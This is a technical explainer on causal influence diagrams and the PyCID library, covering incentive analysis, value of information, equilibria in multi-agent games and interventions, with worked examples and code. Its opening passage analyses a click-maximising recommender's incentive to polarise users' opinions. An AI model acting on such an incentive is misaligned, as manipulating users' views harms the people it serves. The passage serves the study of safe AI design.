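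For a moderate user, a moderate post gets 0.5 expected clicks and a polarising post gets 0.8. The best policy is to show everyone polarising posts, which averages 0.9 clicks per post. Suppose a moderate user sees the polarising post, but their opinion develops as if the post had been moderate. The user stays moderate and does not click, so expected clicks fall from 0.8 to 0, which shows that there is an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinion. The model of the user's opinions does not increase expected clicks, because the best policy shows everyone the same type of post. Using predicted clicks as the reward would remove the incentive, but the recommender would then show moderate users moderate posts, and actual clicks would average 0.75 per post, a drop of 0.15.

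If a polarising post converts moderate users with probability 0.4 instead, it gets only 0.4 clicks from them, so the best policy is to show them moderate posts, which polarises nobody. Influenced opinion still has an instrumental control incentive, because the recommender's effect on opinions matters to its score. If 40% of moderate users became extreme while seeing a moderate post, clicks from this group would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The incentive in this case is to leave opinions alone, and it vanishes only at a conversion rate of 0. An instrumental control incentive on opinions is a reason to check the numbers, but does not by itself show that the system would manipulate anyone.

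### Is an incentive a prediction about a trained system?

All four concepts describe optimal policies, but a trained system may not have one. Training may stop early or settle on a policy that works well but isn't optimal. Everitt, Fox and colleagues say that behaviour depends not only on incentives but also on computational constraints, the choice of learning algorithm and the system's interface with its environment. They add that value of information makes sense only for an agent that adapts to what it can observe. A model with fixed parameters would gain nothing from a new input until someone retrained it. The theory has also developed largely without tests on real systems, and Carey's thesis contains no AI experiments.

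A trained system may respond to a variable even when it has no incentive to do so. In the redesigned grade predictor, gender has no response incentive, but the arrow from gender to the prediction remains. Every policy scores 0.5, so a trained predictor could, by accident, predict high grades for one gender and low grades for the other.

Carey and colleagues write that incentive analysis predicts behaviour "(imperfectly)" without any knowledge of how the agent works inside, assuming the agent is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. That assumption becomes safer as systems become more capable, and developers can do the analysis before building the system. These seem good reasons to use the tests to choose between designs. For example, if the diagram is right, rewarding predicted clicks removes a reason to manipulate users, whatever learning algorithm the developers choose. The tests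 are much weaker evidence about a finished system. Someone who wants to know whether a particular predictor discriminates by gender could learn more by changing the gender on some applications and checking whether the predictions change.

### Diagrams with more than one decision

Many AI systems act repeatedly, so the restriction to a single decision is a serious limitation. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two workarounds. The first is to treat all the other decisions as chance nodes with fixed rules. But an agent would adjust those rules if it could see or control more, and so would any other agents. The second is to treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision. This works only for a single agent, and it no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to.

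The single-decision test can fail to predict an agent's behavior when a second agent is involved. In a common training method, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. The actor's payoff is the score, and the critic's payoff depends on how well the score predicts the real reward. The action affects the state of the world, but no path leads from that state to the actor's own payoff, so the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. The actor still behaves as if it had one, because the critic has learned which actions lead to rewarding states.

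*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the criterion for value of information to any diagram that passes Lauritzen and Nilsson's solubility test. The method removes nonrequisite information links one at a time, rechecking the others after each removal, until all remaining links are requisite. The order of removal does not affect the result. Nilsson and Lauritzen had already shown in 2000 that the removed links have no value. The 2022 paper adds a proof that every remaining link from a chance node has positive value in at least one model.

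The repetition is necessary because one useless link can make another look useful. Suppose an agent sees *X* before each of two decisions and remembers the first decision when making the second, but only the second affects the payoff. At the first decision, *X* appears requisite because it has an open path to the payoff through the second decision. At the second decision, neither *X* nor the first decision is relevant to the payoff once the agent has chosen, so both links into it can be removed. The first decision then affects nothing, so its link from *X* can be removed too.

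Proving that the surviving links can have value took new techniques, because the agent can often wait and use the information at a later decision instead. If the agent sees a random bit *X* before both decisions and earns 1 point when its second choice equals *X*, seeing *X* at the first decision is worthless. Van Merwijk and colleagues avoid this by giving the later decision a task that depends on the earlier one. In a small version, there are two hidden random bits, numbered 0 and 1, and the first choice determines which one the agent sees. At the second decision, the agent names one of the two bits and states its value. It earns 1 point if the value is right and another if the bit's number equals *X*. An agent that sees *X* from the start asks to see bit *X* and earns 2 points. An agent that sees *X* only at the second decision will have asked for the wrong bit half the time. It then does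 best to name bit *X* and guess its value, which earns 1.5 points on average. Its overall average is 1.75, so seeing *X* at the first decision is worth 0.25 points.

The theorem does not cover links through which an agent remembers its own earlier decisions, and the test can be wrong for these links. If two decisions affect the same payoff and the second observes the first, the link between them passes the test. But the link has no value, whatever the diagram's parameters are, because an agent that follows a fixed plan already knows what it did.

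Van Merwijk and colleagues write that they have added their test to PyCID, replacing a version limited to one decision. Their paper dates from February 2022, well before the last release, but the documentation from Fox and colleagues still mentions only single decisions. The example with two decisions and one payoff shows which version is installed:

```python
cid = pycid.CID(
    [('X', 'D1'), ('X', 'D2'), ('D1', 'D2'), ('D2', 'U')],
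    decisions=['D1', 'D2'],
    utilities=['U'],
)
pycid.admits_voi(cid, 'D1', 'X')
```

The correct answer is `False`. A version that checks each link only once returns `True`, and one that requires a single decision should raise an error.

Van Merwijk and colleagues left the other three incentives to future work, so PyCID's results for them on a diagram with several decisions would not be backed by the same proof. Even for value of information, there is still no complete test for diagrams that fail the solubility test, such as those of agents that forget. Carey shows that in many of these diagrams, an observation that the best existing test cannot rule out does have value in some model. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues wrote that they hoped causal games would provide the basis for a theory of incentives with several agents. For games, PyCID offers a function for reasoning patterns, a related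 classification of why a player would care about a decision.

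## Splitting a game into subgames and computing its equilibria

In a game, each agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others, so a program cannot simply optimise one agent after another, but it can often solve some decisions before others. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that uses the graph to find the decisions that can be solved first, solves them, and uses the answers to solve the rest. PyCID implements this method, which builds on an algorithm that Daphne Koller and Brian Milch published in 2003.

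### When one decision rule depends on another

Suppose two autonomous taxis from rival companies approach two neighbouring hotels, one expensive and one cheap. The first taxi chooses a hotel to stop at. The second sees that choice before making its own, so it doesn't need to know the first taxi's decision rule. The first taxi's best choice, however, depends on how the second will respond.

In general, one decision rule depends on another if a change to the other rule can force the agent to act differently after an observation that was already possible. Koller and Milch call this strategic relevance, and they give a d-separation test for it. To check whether the rule at $D$ depends on the rule at $D'$, the program adds a new node $\hat{D}'$ with a single arrow into $D'$. This node represents the choice of rule at $D'$. If agent $i$ makes decision $D$, the rule at $D$ can depend on the rule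 at $D'$ when

$$\hat{D}' \not\perp \left(\mathbf{U}^i \cap \mathrm{Desc}_D\right) \mid D, \mathrm{Pa}_D.$$

The new node must be d-connected to one of agent $i$'s utility nodes downstream of $D$, given $D$ and everything the agent observes at $D$.

The path $\hat{D}_2 \to D_2 \to U_1$ leads from the second taxi's rule to the first taxi's utility. The first taxi does not observe $D_2$, so nothing blocks this path, and the first taxi's rule depends on the second's. Every path from $\hat{D}_1$ starts with a chain through $D_1$. The second taxi observes $D_1$, which blocks all these paths, so its rule does not depend on the first taxi's.

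An agent's decision rule can still matter to another agent that sees its choice. In the job market example, the hiring system sees whether the worker has a degree, but what the system can infer from a degree about the worker's temperament depends on which workers choose to get one.

The relevance graph shows these dependencies. Its nodes are the decisions, and Hammond and colleagues draw an arrow from each decision to every decision it depends on. The taxi game has one arrow, from $D_1$ to $D_2$. The prisoner's dilemma has arrows both ways, because neither prisoner sees the other's choice and both choices affect both sentences. Hammond and colleagues reversed the arrows in their 2023 paper, so readers should check which convention a diagram uses.

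In PyCID, `pycid.RelevanceGraph(macid).draw()` draws the relevance graph, and `macid.is_r_reachable('D1', 'D2')` tests a single pair of decisions for r-reachability. The test returns `True` for both argument orders in the prisoner's dilemma but should do so for only one in the taxi game, so the taxi game is convenient for checking which order to use.

Like the incentive tests, this test shows what could happen under some set of payoffs. Fox and colleagues say that each prisoner would be better off knowing the other's policy, but with the payoffs they use, defecting is best whatever the other prisoner does, so neither would gain from knowing it. A program that uses only the graph will still treat each decision as dependent on the other.

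### From the relevance graph to subgames

Decisions that lie on a cycle in the relevance graph have to be solved together, so the program puts them into groups in which each decision depends on every other, directly or through other members. A decision on no cycle forms a group by itself. Treating each group as a single node gives a graph with no cycles, so at least one group depends on no other. The program can solve that group first and work back from there.

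Koller and Milch's "road example" shows how much splitting can simplify a game. It has six decisions with dense dependencies, but they fall into three pairs. A program can solve the pairs one after another and never has to consider all six decisions at once.

A subgame is a part of the diagram that a program can solve without knowing the policies chosen in the rest. Hammond and colleagues require it to meet two conditions:

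- it contains every node whose decision rule, probabilities or payoffs could change the best choice at one of its decisions;
- if it contains two nodes, it also contains every node on any directed path between them.

If nodes outside a subgame have arrows into it, the program solves the subgame once for each combination of those nodes' values. The second taxi's decision and payoff form a subgame with two versions, one for each hotel the first taxi might choose. The whole game also counts as a subgame, and any smaller subgame is called proper. The prisoner's dilemma has no proper subgame that contains a decision.

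### Why a diagram can reveal more subgames than a game tree

Game theorists defined subgames for game trees long before anyone drew games as influence diagrams. In a tree, a subgame starts at one point and includes everything after it. It cannot contain only part of an information set, which is a group of points that an agent cannot tell apart when it chooses.

This last condition can hide parts of a game that are easy to separate. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) describes a taxi that decides whether to offer a passenger, Alice, a discount. The taxi knows whether it has met its quota of journeys, and it incurs a penalty if Alice refuses when the quota is unmet. Alice sees the price but not the journey count, and the count doesn't affect her payoff.

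The tree for this game first branches on whether the taxi has met its quota. Alice cannot tell which branch she is on, so each of her information sets includes a node on each branch. Any smaller subtree that contains one of her choices would split an information set, so the tree has no proper subgames. In the diagram, her decision depends only on her own payoffs, so her decision and utility nodes form a subgame.

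The difference affects which equilibria count as reasonable. Suppose Alice gains 1 from a full-price trip, 3 from a discounted trip and 0 from refusing. The taxi earns 5 from a full-price trip and 3 from a discounted one. If Alice refuses, the taxi earns 0 when it has met its quota and −1 when it hasn't. In one Nash equilibrium, Alice threatens to refuse full-price trips and the taxi always offers the discount. But if the taxi did offer full price, Alice would get 0 by refusing and 1 by accepting, so the taxi has no reason to believe her threat.

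A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. The tree's only subgame is the whole game, so the equilibrium with Alice's threat is subgame perfect there. It is not subgame perfect in the diagram, where she has to accept a full-price offer if she receives one. Hammond and colleagues prove that every subgame perfect equilibrium of the diagram is also one in the corresponding tree, but the tree may have others.

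A subgame in a diagram can also come at the start of a game, whereas a subgame in a tree always runs to the end. If the first player's payoff doesn't depend on what anyone does later, a program can solve the first decision separately.

### Solving the parts in order

PyCID's method is a generalised form of backward induction, the standard way of solving a game tree from its last move. Hammond and colleagues set it out as follows:

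1. Give every decision a starting rule that chooses each option with positive probability.
2. List the subgames so that each one comes before any larger subgame that contains it. If several subgames contain the same decisions, keep only the one with the fewest nodes.
3. Take the first subgame on the list. Any decisions that earlier steps have solved are now chance nodes, with their rules as probability tables.
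4. If only one unsolved decision remains in the subgame, choose the option with the highest expected utility for its owner after each observation.
5. If several remain, convert the subgame to a game tree and have Gambit find an equilibrium.
6. Fix the resulting rules and move on to the next subgame, until the whole game is solved.

Two options sometimes tie at step 4, and the choice between them can change what other agents do earlier in the game. When PyCID searches for pure equilibria, it copies the partial solution for each tied option and continues with every copy. It can therefore return every pure subgame perfect equilibrium, whereas Koller and Milch's algorithm returns only one equilibrium.

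Koller and Milch had already shown that splitting a game can greatly reduce the computation needed to find an equilibrium. In their 2023 paper, Hammond and colleagues measured this reduction on a series of games with up to nine agents, each of whom shows heads or tails. The first agent earns 1 if everyone shows heads and 0 otherwise. The others form pairs, and each pair plays matching pennies.

Each pair forms a subgame, where the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probability. The first agent should then show heads, which earns 1/256 on average in the nine-agent game, while tails earns nothing. The tree for this game has $2^9 = 512$ endings and no proper subgames. Solving the diagram by subgames requires only four small trees with four endings each, plus one comparison for the first agent. This was three orders of magnitude faster, averaged over seven runs.

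These games suit the method unusually well because no pair affects any other. If all the decisions form a single group, the game can't be split, and the two approaches take about the same time.

### Converting a group of decisions to a game tree

Gambit cannot read an influence diagram, so PyCID converts the diagram into a game tree. It orders the variables so that each comes after its parents, then branches on each variable in turn. Each branch from a chance node gets its probability from the node's table. Two points in the tree belong to the same information set if they represent the same decision and the agent has observed the same values at both.

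The simplest conversion branches on every chance node and decision. PyCID keeps only the decisions and the variables that an agent observes when making them, and averages the payoffs over everything else. The smaller tree is enough to find the equilibria, but the original diagram can't always be recovered from it.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the saving with two warehouse robots. The first robot fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly. If it moves quickly, it breaks something with probability 1/3. The second robot sees how fast the first is moving and decides whether to patrol. A patrol repairs any damage but obstructs the first robot with probability 1/2.

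The first robot earns 5 for a quick order and 2 for a slow one, minus 3 for a breakage, and an obstructed robot earns 0. The second earns 6 if everything ends up in working order and pays 1 to patrol. Neither robot observes a breakage before it acts, so the tree doesn't need a branch for it. This leaves four endings instead of eight, with these expected payoffs (the first robot's payoff comes first):

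| | Patrol | No patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Slow | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

For example, if the first robot moves quickly and the second doesn't patrol, the first earns 5 − 3 × 1/3 = 4 on average and the second earns 6 × 2/3 = 4.

PyCID can also save a tree as a file for Gambit's graphical program. Users can then inspect the tree, look for dominated strategies (ones that another strategy always matches or beats), or see what an agent should believe at each point.

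### The taxi game in full

Fox and colleagues give payoffs for the two taxis at the hotels. In the syntax of current PyCID versions, the model is:

```python
payoff = {('e', 'e'): (2, 2), ('e', 'c'): (5, 3),
          ('c', 'e'): (3, 5), ('c', 'c'): (1, 1)}
macid = pycid.MACID(
    [('D1', 'D2'), ('D1', 'U1'), ('D1', 'U2'),
     ('D2', 'U1'), ('D2', 'U2')],
    agent_decisions={1: ['D1'], 2: ['D2']},
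    agent_utilities={1: ['U1'], 2: ['U2']},
)
macid.add_cpds(
    D1=['e', 'c'],
    D2=['e', 'c'],
    U1=lambda D1, D2: payoff[D1, D2][0],
    U2=lambda D1, D2: payoff[D1, D2][1],
)
```

Here `e` is the expensive hotel and `c` the cheap one. A taxi alone at the expensive hotel earns 5, and one alone at the cheap hotel earns 3. If the taxis stop at the same hotel, each earns 2 at the expensive one or 1 at the cheap one.

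The first taxi has two pure policies. The second has four, because it can respond differently to each choice it sees. The table gives the payoffs for all eight combinations, with the first taxi's payoff first and the Nash equilibria in bold.

| Second taxi's policy | First taxi chooses expensive | First taxi chooses cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Take the other hotel | **5, 3** | 3, 5 |
| Always expensive | 2, 2 | **3, 5** |
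| Always cheap | **5, 3** | 1, 1 |
| Take the same hotel | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

To check whether a cell is an equilibrium, we compare the first taxi's payoff with its payoff in the other cell of the same row, and the second taxi's payoff with its payoffs in the rest of the column. The top left cell is an equilibrium because the first taxi would drop from 5 to 3 by switching, and no other policy would earn the second taxi more than 3. The top right cell is not, because the first taxi could switch and earn 5 instead of 3.

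PyCID first solves the second taxi's decision, which is in the only proper subgame. If the first taxi is at the expensive hotel, the second chooses the cheap one, where it earns 3 instead of 2. If the first is at the cheap hotel, the second chooses the expensive one, where it earns 5 instead of 1. PyCID then holds this rule fixed and solves the first taxi's decision. The first taxi chooses the expensive hotel, where it earns 5 instead of 3. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is therefore for the first taxi to choose the expensive hotel and the second to choose whichever hotel the first did not, with payoffs of 5 and 3.

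The other two equilibria both contain a threat that the second taxi would not want to carry out. In one, the second taxi always goes to the expensive hotel, so the first does better at the cheap one and the second earns 5. But if the first taxi went to the expensive hotel anyway, the second would earn 2 by following it and 3 by going to the cheap one.

In the remaining equilibrium, the second taxi always goes to the cheap hotel. If the first taxi were also there, the second would earn 1 instead of the 5 it could get at the expensive hotel. This threat doesn't change the outcome, because the first taxi prefers the expensive hotel anyway. The payoffs are again 5 and 3, so a user who compares only payoffs could mistake this equilibrium for the subgame perfect one.

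These commands list the decisions in each subgame, the pure Nash equilibria and the pure subgame perfect equilibrium:

```python
macid.decs_in_each_maid_subgame()
macid.get_ne(solver='enumpure')
macid.get_spe(solver='enumpure')
```

The first returns `[{'D2'}, {'D1', 'D2'}]`. The second should return three equilibria and the third should return one. Each equilibrium is a list of decision rules, which the user can add to the model with `add_cpds`.

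A user can look for empty threats by forcing the choices that an equilibrium never reaches:

`macid.expected_utility({}, intervention={'D1': 'c', 'D2': 'c'}, agent=2)`

This gives 1, and replacing the second `'c'` with `'e'` gives 5, so the second taxi should not follow the first to the cheap hotel. Passing `D1` as an observation wouldn't work if the first taxi always chooses the expensive hotel, because the observation would have probability zero.

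### What each solver can miss

The `solver` setting selects one of Gambit's methods. Three of them illustrate the main differences:

- `enumpure` finds every pure equilibrium but no others. For matching pennies, it returns an empty list.
- `enummixed` also finds mixed equilibria, but only in games with two players.
- `simpdiv` works with any number of players. It searches numerically for one approximate equilibrium, so it can miss others.

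`enumpure` can miss equilibria even when it returns several. For example, if two players each choose 0 or 1 and both earn 1 when their choices match, it finds the equilibrium where both choose 0 and the one where both choose 1, but misses the one where both choose at random with equal probability.

The taxi game has infinitely many Nash equilibria once the taxis can randomise. Suppose the first taxi chooses the cheap hotel, and the second would follow it to the expensive hotel with probability $r$. The first taxi would earn $2r + 5(1 - r) = 5 - 3r$ by switching to the expensive hotel. It earns 3 at the cheap hotel, so it has no reason to switch if $r$ is at least 2/3, and every such value gives a Nash equilibrium. When there are infinitely many equilibria, `enummixed` returns only the extreme points, from which the user can construct the others. The subgame perfect equilibrium is still unique,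 because each taxi has a strictly best choice at every step.

The 2023 paper by Hammond and colleagues describes PyCID as finding pure equilibria itself and passing two-player games to Nashpy, a Python library, to find mixed ones. Recent versions of PyCID use Gambit for both.

### Allowing for mistakes

Subgame perfection cannot exclude an implausible equilibrium if the game has no proper subgames. Suppose two governments simultaneously decide whether to cyberattack each other. If neither attacks, both get 0. If both attack, both get −1. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 0 and the other gets −3. Mutual peace is a Nash equilibrium because neither government gains by attacking alone. But attacking gives a government the same payoff as not attacking if the other side is peaceful, and 2 more if the other side attacks, so even a tiny chance of being attacked makes attacking the better choice.

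A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium has to allow for such mistakes. The definition uses versions of the game in which every agent must choose each option with at least some small probability. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if these altered games have equilibria that approach it as the probabilities shrink to zero. With the payoffs above, mutual attack meets this condition but peace does not. Hammond and colleagues reach the same result for their version of this game.

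Trembling-hand perfection can also rule out some subgame perfect equilibria, as the warehouse robot example shows. The second robot's best response is to patrol if the first moves quickly and not to patrol if the first moves slowly. The first robot then earns 2 at either speed, so both speeds give a subgame perfect equilibrium. If the second robot makes the wrong choice 1% of the time, the first robot earns 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 4 = 2.02 on average by moving quickly and 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.99 by moving slowly. Only the equilibrium where the first robot moves quickly is therefore trembling-hand perfect.

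Neither paper by Hammond and colleagues lists a PyCID function for finding trembling-hand perfect equilibria. A user can approximate one by adding a chance node after each decision, using `noisy_copy` to make the node copy the choice with probability 0.99, and redirecting the decision's outgoing arrows to start from the new node. The user then solves the game again with smaller and smaller error rates. Any equilibrium that the solutions approach is trembling-hand perfect. Other equilibria might also be trembling-hand perfect, but under a different pattern of mistakes, such as one where some errors are much rarer than others.

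### When agents forget

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game if agents can coordinate their random choices across their own decisions, which they do by picking a complete pure policy at random before the game starts. PyCID instead returns a separate decision rule for each decision, and these rules randomise independently. If an agent forgets what it knew or did earlier, the game may have no equilibrium in rules of this kind.

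Fox and colleagues give a version of matching pennies where one player, Bob, has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, by which time he has forgotten what he submitted. If his two moves differ, he loses automatically. Suppose that he wins if his coin matches Alice's, and that a win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

If Alice always shows the same side, Bob's best policy is to choose that side both times, and Alice should then switch. She must therefore randomise, which she will do only if Bob is equally likely to submit and confirm heads as tails. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that he chooses heads at his first and second decisions. Alice's condition is

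$$pq = (1 - p)(1 - q), \quad \text{so} \quad p + q = 1.$$

Bob's moves then differ with probability $p^2 + (1 - p)^2$, which is at least one half, and he loses at least 0.5 on average. He could avoid this by always choosing heads or always choosing tails, since at least one of these would earn him 0 or more. So no pair of separate decision rules for Bob can be part of an equilibrium. If he could toss a coin before his first move and follow it at both decisions, he and Alice could each show heads half the time, and neither would gain by changing.

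The relevance graph gives a warning of this problem. An agent has *sufficient recall* if the arrows among its own decisions form no cycle. Bob's two decisions depend on each other, so he doesn't have it. An agent that remembers everything always has sufficient recall, and so does one that forgets only things that no longer matter. The table gives the guarantees that Fox and colleagues state:

| Relevance graph | Equilibrium that must exist | Example |
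|---|---|---|
| No cycles | Pure | Taxi game |
| Cycles, but none among a single agent's decisions | Independent randomisation at each decision | Matching pennies |
| A cycle among one agent's decisions | Coordinated randomisation | Forgetful Bob |

A game can have a simpler equilibrium than the table guarantees. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, has a cycle and a pure equilibrium.

If every agent has sufficient recall, the game also has a subgame perfect equilibrium. Without sufficient recall, it may have none, even with coordinated randomisation. Hammond and colleagues show this with a four-agent game in which one agent has to correlate two of its choices. A later agent's best response then depends on a decision that the graph test had classified as irrelevant, and no single rule is best in every subgame.

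If a relevance graph has a cycle among one agent's decisions, a user should check any result from PyCID by testing whether that agent could gain by changing several decision rules at once. The user can also add a fair coin as a chance node, with information links to all of that agent's decisions. The coin gives Bob's game an equilibrium, but other games may need a different random device. Adding it changes the model, so it makes sense only if the real agent could coordinate its decisions this way.

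Some agents forget even whether they have already made a decision. A standard example is a driver who passes two exits and can't tell them apart. Taking the first exit pays 0, taking the second pays 4, and taking neither pays 1. A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never does gets 1. Exiting with probability 1/3 does better, with an expected payoff of

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

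Hammond and colleagues use one decision for the driver's rule, followed by a chance node for what happens at each exit. Two ordinary decision nodes would let the driver use a different rule at each exit. In PyCID, the options for the single decision could be the exit probabilities 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, of which 1/3 gives the highest payoff.

If agents can share a source of randomness, more equilibria become possible. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator randomly chooses a pure policy for each agent and tells each agent only its own, and no agent gains by disobeying. Fox and colleagues also define a version where the mediator gives each recommendation only when the agent reaches the decision. In their hiring example, this raises the applicant's expected payoff from 0 to 3.5 and the employer's from 6 to 6.5. The PyCID papers don't list a function for either type.

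### Why a player cares about a decision

An equilibrium specifies what each player should do but doesn't explain why the choice matters to that player. Avi Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal classified the possible reasons in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* (2007), and PyCID can find them from the graph. There are four:

- **Direct effect.** The decision affects the player's own payoff without going through another player's decision. Both taxis at the hotels have this reason.
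- **Manipulation.** The decision changes which option is best for another player, who learns of it and responds. By taking the expensive hotel, the first taxi makes the cheap one the better choice for the second.
- **Signalling.** The player knows something that another player would like to know, and its choice gives information about it. The worker who gets a degree to show an employer that they are hard-working is an example.
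- **Revealing or denying.** The decision controls what another player finds out, even if the player making it doesn't know the information. A seller might decide whether a buyer may inspect a used car, without knowing the car's condition.

More than one of these reasons can apply to a decision. If none applies, and the other players don't respond to irrelevant information, the player is indifferent between the options. A program can then replace the decision with a chance node and solve a smaller game.

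PyCID can also use the patterns, and a related method from Milch and Koller for finding information that players can ignore, to remove unnecessary arrows. This can remove equilibria as well. Suppose the two players who earn 1 for matching choices both see a coin toss before they choose. They can coordinate by following the coin, although it has no effect on their payoffs. They could also both ignore it, because each has a reason to watch the coin only if the other does. Removing both information links deletes the equilibrium where they follow the coin and leaves the ones where they ignore it.

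The main benefit is a smaller game tree, because the tree has to branch on everything any agent observes. Removing a yes-or-no observation halves the number of endings if no other decision in the tree uses it.

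## Computing the effect of an intervention

Once every decision in a diagram or game has a decision rule, the model is an ordinary causal Bayesian network, and a user can compute the effect of forcing a variable to a value from outside the model. The result often differs from what one would predict after observing that value. In a game, the effect also depends on whether the agents know about the intervention when they choose their policies.

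### Observing a value and setting it

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and the other half are mildly ill. Doctors give a medicine to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Of the severe patients, 50% recover with the medicine and 30% without it. Of the mild ones, 90% recover with it and 80% without it. The medicine therefore helps both groups.

The patients who receive the medicine nevertheless do worse than the others. Of those who receive it, 80% are severe cases, so their recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. Of those who do not, only 20% are severe cases, and their rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70. If the hospital instead gave the medicine to everyone, half the recipients would be severe cases, and the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. If it gave the medicine to nobody, the rate would be 0.55.

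With $s$ for severity, $m$ for receiving the medicine and $r$ for recovery, the two calculations are

$$\Pr(r \mid m) = \sum_s \Pr(s \mid m)\,\Pr(r \mid s, m), \qquad \Pr(r \mid do(m)) = \sum_s \Pr(s)\,\Pr(r \mid s, m).$$

The notation $do(m)$ means that someone sets the variable to $m$ from outside. Seeing that a patient received the medicine is evidence that the patient is severely ill, but giving a patient the medicine does not make the illness severe.

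In PyCID, observations go into the `context` argument and forced values into the `intervention` argument:

```python
rate = {(0, 0): 0.8, (0, 1): 0.9, (1, 0): 0.3, (1, 1): 0.5}
cbn = pycid.CausalBayesianNetwork(
    [('S', 'M'), ('S', 'R'), ('M', 'R')])
cbn.add_cpds(
    S=pycid.bernoulli(0.5),
    M=lambda S: pycid.bernoulli(0.8 if S == 1 else 0.2),
    R=lambda S, M: pycid.bernoulli(rate[S, M]),
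)
cbn.expected_value(['R'], context={'M': 1})
cbn.expected_value(['R'], context={}, intervention={'M': 1})
```

The last two lines should give 0.58 and 0.70. The library also has a function that computes the total effect of changing a variable from one value to another. Here, that effect is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15.

The method `expected_utility` takes the same two arguments. The spot check of the prisoner's dilemma passed the prisoners' choices as observations rather than interventions, which made no difference because nothing in that model affects both a choice and a payoff. When a variable has parents, mixing up the two arguments can reverse a conclusion, as it would for this medicine.

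### Cutting arrows by hand

A user can get the same result from a program that has no intervention command. An intervention overrides whatever normally determines the variable, so the user copies the model and, in the copy, deletes every arrow into that variable, keeps the arrows out of it, and gives it a table with all the probability on the forced value. In the example, the user deletes the arrow from severity to medicine, and the resulting recovery rate is 0.70. Entering the medicine as evidence in the original model would give 0.58.

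The R package bnlearn has a function that deletes the arrows automatically. Its documentation page *Interventions and counterfactuals* uses the standard name for the resulting graph, "mutilated network".

pyAgrum's function `causalImpact` works on Bayesian networks and looks for a formula that gives the effect of the intervention. According to pyAgrum's documentation, it returns `None` in place of a result if the graph does not determine the effect. This would happen in the hospital example if nobody had recorded severity. PyCID avoids the problem only because it requires a table for every variable, so the user has to find the numbers for severity somewhere.

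With an influence diagram, the user also has to decide when to run the solver. If it runs after the arrows are cut, it will find new optimal rules for the changed model, which may not be what the user wanted.

### Do the agents know about the intervention?

Cutting arrows leaves every other table unchanged, including the agents' decision rules. This is correct if the agents find out about the intervention too late to change their policies. Hammond and colleagues call this a post-policy intervention. In a pre-policy intervention, the agents learn of the change first and choose policies for the new situation. The distinction depends on who has the information, not on when the moves take place, so the rest of this section calls post-policy interventions *unannounced* and pre-policy interventions *announced*.

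In code, the user solves the model and then intervenes if the intervention is unannounced, but changes the model first and then solves it if the intervention is announced. Response incentives are defined using unannounced interventions, and the value of control is defined using announced ones.

The job market game from Hammond and colleagues shows how much the answers can differ. The firm's hiring system observes a worker's education but not their temperament, which is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if they are hard-working or 2 if they are lazy. The firm's payoff is 3 for hiring a hard-working worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard-working one and 0 for rejecting a lazy one.

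If a share $h$ of applicants with the same education are hard-working, hiring them earns the firm $3h - 2(1 - h)$ on average and rejecting them earns $-h$. Hiring is better when $h$ is above 1/3. The game has three families of equilibria:

- **Nobody goes to university.** The system hires applicants without a degree, since half of them are hard-working. It never meets a graduate, so its probability $q$ of hiring one can be anything from 0 to 1. The worker's expected payoff is 5.
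- **Half of the hard-working workers go, and no lazy ones do.** The system hires every graduate and 80% of the others. Exactly a third of those without a degree are hard-working, so the firm gains nothing by changing the 80%. A hard-working worker gets 4 with or without a degree, and a lazy one gets 4 by staying away. The expected payoff is 4.
- **Everyone goes.** The system hires every graduate and would hire someone without a degree with a probability of at most 0.6. The worker gets 5 minus an average cost of 1.5, which is 3.5.

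The model doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents play, so a query has one answer for each equilibrium. For example, the expected payoff of a worker who is observed to have gone to university is either 4 or 3.5. Equilibria where nobody goes are excluded because the observation is impossible in them.

### The same intervention under both readings

Suppose the government sends every worker to university and the hiring system keeps its old rule. University reduces the worker's payoff by 1.5 on average, and the worker gets the job with probability $q$, the probability that the system hires a graduate. If the agents were playing an equilibrium where no worker goes to university, the worker's expected payoff is $5q - 1.5$, which can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues give only these two endpoints. In the other equilibria, the system hires every graduate, so the expected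 payoff is 3.5.

If the government announces the policy first, the system can take into account that half of all graduates are now hard-working. It hires them all, and 3.5 is the only answer.

Hammond and colleagues also consider a lottery that sends half of all workers to university, whatever their temperament. The table shows the worker's expected payoff under each policy.

| | No intervention | Everyone sent | Lottery |
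|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced, nobody was going | 5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | 1.75 to 4.25 |
| Unannounced, half of the hard-working were going | 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Unannounced, everyone was going | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 to 3.25 |
| Announced | – | 3.5 | 4.25 |

Announcing the lottery gives the worker the best payoff that an unannounced lottery could give. The announcement lets the system take into account that a degree is not evidence of temperament, so it hires everyone.

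The ranges still support definite conclusions. Sending everyone to university does not make the worker better off in any equilibrium, though in some it makes no difference. Hammond and colleagues suggest asking whether a claim holds in every equilibrium or in at least one. A user can also report the highest and lowest answers, or assign a probability to each equilibrium and average the answers.

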